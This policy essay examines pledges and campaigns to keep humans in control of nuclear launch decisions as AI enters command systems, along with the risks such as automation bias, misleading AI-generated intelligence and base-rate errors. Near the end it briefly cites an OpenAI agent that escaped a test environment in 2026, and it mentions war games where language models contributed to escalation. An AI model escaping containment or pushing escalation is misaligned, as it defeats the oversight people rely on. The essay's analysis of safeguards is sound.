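The usual terms for human involvement come from weapons policy. Under a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a human operator must select specific targets and authorize an attack on them. A person "on the loop" can stop the system, but it chooses and attacks targets without waiting for approval. A fully automated system operates without human involvement. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet it last reviewed in July 2026, includes these distinctions.

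With a human in the loop, a missile launches only if someone gives the order, whereas with a human on the loop, it launches unless someone stops it in time. The difference matters most when people hesitate or nobody can reach them.

The Pentagon's definition covers choosing and attacking targets, which is only the last part of a nuclear decision. Before that, officers interpret warnings and prepare options for the president. Governments have had to say for themselves how much of this process humans should control, and their answers differ.

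### What states promised

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official American body, proposed the principle before campaigners took it up. In 2021 it recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons." It also wanted the United States to talk separately with Russia and China about how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

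Britain promised in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. In a joint paper that August for a review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated the promise in its October Nuclear Posture Review and added the phrase "in the loop."

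In the spring of 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and other members of Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have prohibited federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to choose targets for one, unless the system was under "meaningful human control." The sponsors said the bill would put existing Pentagon policy into law. Congress never passed it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

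Congress did include a weaker provision in the annual defense law for fiscal 2025. It made it U.S. policy that AI should not weaken the rule requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the 2023 bill, the provision does not cut off any funding. It also covers only the execution of a decision, not the choice of targets beforehand.

The table shows how the wording has varied. The quotations come from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, which uses an unofficial machine translation for Russia.

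| Date | Who made the statement | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress | "execution" of the president's decisions |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems" that use AI, with people taking "ultimate responsibility" |
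| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 | Russia | The whole nuclear field, where human judgment plays "a decisive role" |
| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing the President's decisions," in all cases |

Pakistan has also said it supports the principle. In 2024 it endorsed the outcome document of a military AI summit in South Korea, which used almost the same words as the 2022 joint commitment. The fact sheet lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

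### "Informing and executing"

The promise Biden and Xi made on November 16, 2024, was important because it included China, but it covers less than the 2022 commitment. If a computer identifies a radar signal as an incoming missile and alerts the president, who then orders a launch, a human has made "the decision to use nuclear weapons," which satisfies the 2024 statement. Under the 2022 wording, identifying the missile is probably an action "critical to informing" the decision, so a person would have to be involved in that step.

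The broader wording still lets governments decide which actions are critical, and "involvement" might mean anything from checking the raw data to glancing at a screen.

The American wording also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration repeated the promise without those four words in its 2026 report for that year's review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association calls this a reaffirmation of existing policy, which is the most natural reading. Read strictly, though, the newer version no longer requires a person at every critical step.

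Russia has been the most open about avoiding precise commitments. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it accepted human control as an important constraint on military AI, but it did not want international agreements to use terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law has no clear definition of them. The objection has some merit, but it also helps Russia avoid precise commitments, since states can't write a definition into law if they keep the term out of their agreements.

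### How the campaigners worked

The Arms Control Association has mostly used the methods it developed for older nuclear issues. On August 20, 2024, it published an appeal, *Keep a 'Human in the Loop' on Nuclear Weapons Decisions*. Of the six appeals it lists from June 2024 through December 2025, this was the only one about AI. The others were about nuclear testing, a new American missile, and limits or talks on nuclear arsenals, so AI was still a small part of its public lobbying.

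The association's fact sheet on the human in the loop collects scattered promises from seven governments, so a reporter or congressional aide can compare them and notice when one changes. In it, the association also notes that states have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing any.

Former officers lend authority to the association, much as former officials do to the biosecurity groups. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so a warning from him is harder for the Pentagon to dismiss than one from a disarmament campaigner. He wrote about AI and nuclear decisions for *Arms Control Today* in 2025. The New Republic quoted him the following June, and the association made him the featured speaker at a briefing in Washington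 in September 2026.

The Arms Control Association announced the briefing in an August newsletter, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). In it, director Daryl Kimball asked for donations, called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient," and wrote that the world's nuclear-armed states "are rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear weapons operations." The fact sheet, which the association had reviewed only a month earlier, is more cautious and describes AI in nuclear command and control as a possibility. Kimball's claim has some support in the American case. In a July speech, published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quoted the commander of US nuclear forces as saying that AI is "now integral" to the command's work. Outsiders know far less about the other eight nuclear-armed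 states.

Much of the campaign relies on networks of experts who already knew each other from nuclear work. The European Leadership Network, the association's partner on new military technologies since 2021, has continued to comment on AI. Pugwash, which has brought together scientists from rival countries since the 1950s, helped organize the campaign's largest meeting.

### The Rome Declaration

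That meeting, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, took place at the pope's summer estate outside Rome from July 14 to 16, 2026. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), it was initiated by a doctors' group, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and the organizers of an earlier assembly in Chicago. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) says the meeting aimed to examine how AI and nuclear weapons together create new dangers and to build public pressure to reduce them.

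The Chicago meeting in July 2025 had been smaller and mainly about nuclear weapons, while the meeting a year later gave AI equal prominence. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts attended the Chicago meeting, according to an editor's note on the Nobel Laureate Assembly's declaration (2025). The University of Chicago reports that they wanted human control over any chain of decisions on nuclear use that involved AI.

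Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people came to the 2026 assembly, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kimball spoke on a panel with Jason Pruet of OpenAI, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao and Andre Geim, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, moderated. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, spoke at the closing press conference.

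More than 30 laureates gathered at Rome's city hall for the signing (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, 2026). The signatories included two peace prize winners, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). The laureates' fame got the declaration noticed, but a Nobel Prize in medicine or economics does not make someone an authority on nuclear command. The nuclear specialists in the room probably knew more about it but would have drawn less attention on their own.

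*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It calls for a treaty that would preserve "meaningful human control" by banning the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons. It also calls for nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which they check their own systems for ways an accidental or unauthorized launch could happen.

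The word "reckless" may make the treaty easier to support, since no government will defend recklessness. But a nuclear-armed state could sign it and then call all its uses of AI careful, unless the treaty defined "reckless" or gave someone the power to inspect. Russia also wants to keep phrases such as "meaningful human control" out of international agreements.

Besides this treaty, the participants want nuclear states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide and eventually eliminate their nuclear weapons. They also want AI companies to be liable if their models don't follow published principles, and they want a coordinated way to slow the most advanced AI development. Nearly everyone present could support at least one of these demands. But a government that might accept a rule about launch decisions could easily reject the rest, and the declaration does not rank the demands.

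Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its practical value would depend on what followed. Gryazin wanted governments to turn the principles into rules and AI developers to be open about the relevant systems. Clarke's article, published in the association's own journal, does not name any government that had taken up the treaty.

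### The General Assembly's resolution

By then the General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which Mexico proposed in the autumn of 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, welcomed the resolution as a way to help prevent catastrophe.

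In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly:

- demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command them, including any that use AI;
- urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and showing how this will work in practice;
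- asks states to develop common understandings and ways of building confidence through existing disarmament meetings.

The first demand is broader than anything the nuclear states had promised, because it covers whole command, control and communications systems, not only the launch decision or the actions critical to it. The Assembly said it was concerned that AI could produce false or misleading results and leave people less time to respond.

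The Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The resolution is not legally binding.

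The opposition looks odd at first, because the drafters had quoted several of these governments' own promises. The text took note of the statement by Biden and Xi, and of the British and French commitment on "informing and executing" decisions, but the United States, China, Britain and France all declined to support it.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani 2026) summarizes the reasons these states gave. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command and control, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan wanted the text to cover other risks at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, and to recognize that nuclear states differ in how they run their systems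 and how much they disclose about them.

The American objection has some merit, because the only benefits the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as help with verifying it. Two countries without nuclear weapons raised similar points when they explained their votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes, but said the text could have shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and that the plans for follow-up work were too vague.

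But the resolution doesn't ban AI from nuclear command, so a government could use AI to improve its warning systems and still comply. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a nonbinding text can create. That explanation seems better, because these states had already promised much of what the Assembly was asking. They were willing to state the principle themselves, but not to let other countries define it or ask how they were carrying it out.

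Britain and France joined the United States in voting against the nuclear text, but they did not oppose a separate resolution on military AI in general. This suggests that the three shared a concern about nuclear weapons, apart from the Trump administration's dislike of international rules for AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation warning of "a global governance regime" and links its position to Trump's call for dominance in AI, but the delegation was explaining its vote on the separate resolution.

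Mexico had already weakened the resolution to win support. Egypt, which voted yes, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear states had still refused to support it. The changes may have won over some countries without nuclear weapons, since Switzerland praised Mexico for a more focused and balanced text.

### After the vote

The general resolution on military AI led to a meeting sooner than the nuclear resolution did. States and nongovernmental organizations met in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026, for an informal exchange of views, not a negotiation. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

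The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on its agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. No report of a vote on a second nuclear resolution seems to have appeared by early December, though a vote may have taken place.

The newest call came from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for the countries that join. Its parties held their first review conference in New York that winter. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto spoke at a forum before the conference about the risks of AI in nuclear weapon systems, and that participants heard AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

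At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about adding AI to command systems, the Associated Press reported in 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

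Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law on compensation for victims of French nuclear tests. Neither concerns AI, though they may show that the treaty can embarrass governments over past harm.

### How much the campaign caused

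The dates suggest that the campaigners did not persuade the first governments to accept human control. The American AI commission recommended the principle in 2021, and the three Western nuclear powers made their commitment in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The General Assembly described the British and French commitment as long-standing policy. Governments also had their own reasons to make the promise. Few leaders would want to give a machine control of their most important decision, and they could make the promise without changing anything they were doing.

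The promises also did not become stronger once campaigning increased. No later statement by a nuclear-armed state clearly requires more than the 2022 commitment, and several require less. The US defense law came about four months after the Arms Control Association's letter-writing appeal, so the appeal could have helped. But Congress wrote a narrower principle than the one the Pentagon already had, and the failed 2023 bill is more likely than the appeal to have inspired it.

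There is a better case that the campaign helped the principle spread and last. When Pakistan endorsed the principle, it noted that other states had already made public commitments and urged the rest to do the same. That is fairly direct evidence that one government's promise can make another's more likely, and groups that collect and publicize the promises add to this effect. India made its statement two months after the General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish their policies, though it had abstained on the resolution. The timing is consistent with the vote having had some influence, but nothing India said connects the two. Russia, France and the United States also described their policies in 2026, but in reports for a treaty conference that would have taken place without the resolution.

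The Trump administration also kept the Biden administration's promise almost word for word, even though it revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Public attention may have made the promise embarrassing to drop, but it is at least as likely that the American military wanted to keep it.

The campaigners' clearest achievement is the resolution, in which 118 countries demanded what a few nuclear states had promised. But Mexico did the diplomatic work, and the NGOs' contribution is hard to separate from Mexico's long record on disarmament. The vote also showed the limit of this approach, because the countries that voted yes have no launch systems to control, and the nuclear states were willing to repeat the principle only in their own words. The nuclear states have not yet accepted a shared definition, regular talks or any outside check, all of which would require concessions from them.

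## What a pledge of human control leaves uncovered

A leader who alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons still has to learn from others that an attack is coming, who launched it and what responses are possible. AI could shape all of this information without violating the 2024 pledge by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which covers only the decision itself. Shanahan (2026) warned in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over the weapons.

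### From the first signal to the order

Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a nuclear decision comes at the end of a long process involving many people and systems. The process may take days or weeks, or only minutes if a country plans to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. The table shows the stages of a decision from the first signal to the order.

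| Stage | What people do | What AI could do while a person still gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watch satellites and radars for a launch | Label a signal as a missile, or miss one |
| Assessment | Judge whether the attack is real and who is behind it | Merge sensor data and intelligence into one picture |
| Options | Prepare responses for the leader | Pick targets and draft a short list of plans |
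| Decision | Consult advisers and choose | Summarize the situation or recommend a response |
| Transmission | Send the order to the forces | Route messages and guard the network against hackers |

According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the human in the loop has historically checked warning-system reports and fixed technical problems, as well as making launch decisions. Checking warning data is also one of the main jobs proposed for AI, so AI could take over much of the work the phrase used to describe.

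Direct use of AI in nuclear command seems limited so far. In 2025 Shanahan knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended such use. The American commander who called AI "integral" to the work of the nuclear forces in March 2026 was referring to its use in analyzing large streams of data. An expert interviewed for War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* mentions work on using AI to protect nuclear command networks, but says the Pentagon is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

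AI used in intelligence analysis can still affect a nuclear decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many ordinary military systems feed information into them. Leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they are reading.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 shows how this can happen, although it did not involve a nuclear launch. During the war with Iran, the American military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

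Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

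Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that people were involved at every step. Biddle goes too far in suggesting that the incident could have led to human extinction, since the two countries would have had to escalate from a boarding to all-out nuclear war. CNN also relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

American officials made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when they wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In 2026, AI produced the error and then made it look like a finished intelligence report. The officials who caught it had time to check, which they might not have if missiles were in flight.

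### False confidence

Shanahan worries most that merged data will make leaders too sure of what they know. If two sensors disagree, an officer who looks at both can see that. Software that combines their data may hide the disagreement by showing a single missile track with a single confidence score. It may also count two reports as separate evidence when both come from the same source. An enemy could make these problems worse by tampering with the data used to train the system.

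People under stress also tend to trust a computer over their own judgment, which is known as automation bias. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, worry that officers will gradually mistake a machine's suggestions for their own conclusions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could give decision-makers more information than they can absorb in a crisis.

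AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgment to follow a machine's advice against it. That is probably true of the final choice. But a president has no independent knowledge of what a radar in Alaska detected, and would usually receive the AI's output as a fact in a briefing. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that commanders will receive a list of responses written by an algorithm. A leader can reject everything on the list and still never hear of a better response that the software left out. Su and colleagues also cite several studies and war games in which language models showed that they could contribute to escalation.

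### Why an accurate system can still be wrong

Suppose only one alarm in a million is a real attack, and an AI system checks every alarm. It confirms 99.9 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1 percent of false alarms. These rates are invented. The table uses a billion alarms, far more than any country would ever have, so that every count is a whole number.

| | Real attacks | False alarms |
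|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Alarms the system confirms | 999 | 999,999 |

The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is therefore:

999 ÷ (999 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand

The system is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that its false alarms outnumber its correct warnings a thousand to one. A leader who hears that the system is "99.9 percent accurate" could easily think there is a 99.9 percent chance of an attack. Having a person make the decision would not correct that misunderstanding.

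Real warning systems have protections that this example leaves out, such as the several independent sensors the United States relies on. If a second, equally accurate system confirmed the alarm, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 50 percent. Confirmation by a third such system would raise it to 99.9 percent. But systems that share training data or software may make the same mistakes. If the second system repeated one in ten of the first system's false alarms, the chance of a real attack after both alarms would be only about 1 percent.

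Political context matters just as much. In a severe crisis, perhaps one alarm in a thousand would be real, and a single confirmation would then raise the chance of a real attack to 50 percent. Context can also show that an alarm is false. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than the handful of missiles reported.

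Nobody can know how accurate such a system would be in practice, because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. A system could work well for years and still fail in its first real emergency. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for these tasks.

### Less time, and weapons that are easier to find

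Even if AI detects a threat sooner, leaders might not have more time to think. They lose the extra minutes if a rival's forces also move faster or if military plans come to require a quicker response. Senior officers from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China have warned that AI leaves people too little time to evaluate a situation on the battlefield, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

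India and Pakistan have very little time to assess an incoming missile. In May 2025 India fired a supersonic cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser may have wanted to make India look reckless, but nobody could seriously question a computer's assessment in a few seconds, or even a few minutes. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a strong reason to use more AI.

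AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of any command system. Countries hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. If a rival used AI to find those weapons, their owner might be tempted to fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them. The rival might be tempted to strike first too, and both sides would have a reason to build more weapons. A promise of human control does not address this danger, because a person would still order the attack.

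According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026), Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Some American specialists share the concern. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the United States should consider mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors could reveal where its submarines are.

An attacker would need nearly perfect tracking to feel safe. Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers and its rival has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The rival would have only about an 8 percent chance of finding all 50. On average it would miss two or three, any of which could destroy a city. But the launchers' owner would not know the rival's success rate and might prepare for the worst.

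### The case for some AI

People make mistakes too, and AI could prevent some of them. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) notes that automation and simple AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. Rautenbach argues that newer systems could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that they could also raise the danger "subtly and without warning." The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could process satellite and radar data quickly enough to give leaders more time. In a report for NTI, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list greater confidence in warnings as an opportunity and new paths to nuclear use as a risk.

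The hypothetical warning system would be much better at ruling out an attack than at confirming one. It would correctly dismiss 99.9 percent of false alarms, which could calm many frightened people, but it would also dismiss one real attack in a thousand. A country whose weapons could survive a first strike might accept that risk because it could still retaliate, but a country that feared losing its weapons probably would not.

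The safest uses are in work where people have time to catch mistakes. Shanahan expects AI to be valuable in designing warheads and keeping them safe and secure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds operational planning and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Planning deserves more caution than maintenance, because plans made in peacetime can become a leader's options in a crisis.

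### What governments could do

In February 2026 NTI and four partner groups urged all nuclear-armed states to strengthen safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use, for example through fail-safe reviews. Their statement, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), warns about AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making. The signatories include a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former Pakistani army chief and a former head of India's nuclear forces, but no former Russian official.

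The signatories point out that a country can improve its own safeguards without negotiations, a treaty or verification. That makes fail-safe reviews unusually practical, since every government has a reason to avoid launching by mistake. But a government that reviews itself in secret can overlook awkward findings.

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin writes that a review should test whether anyone could corrupt the data or results, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt or override automated steps. Gryazin wants governments to repeat the reviews as the technology changes, since an AI system that passed last year may behave differently after an update.

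Gryazin also thinks decision-makers should know which assessments come from AI and have the authority and time to disregard them. Shanahan had asked in 2025 that people disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A label on the report about the Chinese ship might have led someone to check it before the aircraft took off. But labels can disappear as analysts summarize each other's work, and if nearly every report carries one, readers will stop noticing them.

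Leaders would have more time if countries took some weapons off high alert or gave up plans for immediate retaliation. But a government that thinks its rival can use AI to find its weapons will be reluctant to make them slower to launch.

Kimball's proposals in a July speech for the Arms Control Association include keeping AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority and forbidding the use of AI to select nuclear targets. The physical barrier would stop a faulty program from setting off a launch by itself, but an officer could still pass the program's false warning to the president. Gryazin wants several layers of such barriers, and cites the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment in 2026. He writes that the escape shows that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough, though it does not show that AI could break into a nuclear command system.

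Rivals could also exchange information. Gryazin suggests that they start by voluntarily explaining their rules for human control, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreeing on how to communicate after an AI-related incident. They could regularly test existing hotlines and set up hotlines where none exist. Kimball would go further and have military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

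### Checking a promise about software

Kimball's proposals are harder to enforce than older arms control agreements. Governments can count missile launchers by satellite, which he argues would let them verify a freeze. Satellites can't detect whether software wrote the options in a president's briefing. A government could show inspectors one version of a program and install another the next day. It would probably refuse to show them the real one, because anyone who understood it could look for ways to fool or disable it.

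The Federation of American Scientists warns that a country may have no way to verify that humans control another country's nuclear weapons. Even with full access to the software, it could not tell whether officers question the software's results or approve them automatically. Kimball does not explain how independent auditors would get into some of the world's most secret facilities.

Some promises are easier to check because they concern equipment or behavior. Satellites can help show whether bombers and land-based missiles are ready for use, and observers could attend certain exercises. An inspector could in principle confirm that no cable connects a warning computer to a launch system, though any government would hesitate to allow the visit.

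Fail-safe reviews avoid this problem because a country benefits from finding its own faults even if no rival sees the results. But because other countries may never see those results, the reviews do little to reassure them. Reassurance matters because, as Shanahan warns, a rival's belief that a country is adding AI to its nuclear command could be destabilizing even if it is false.
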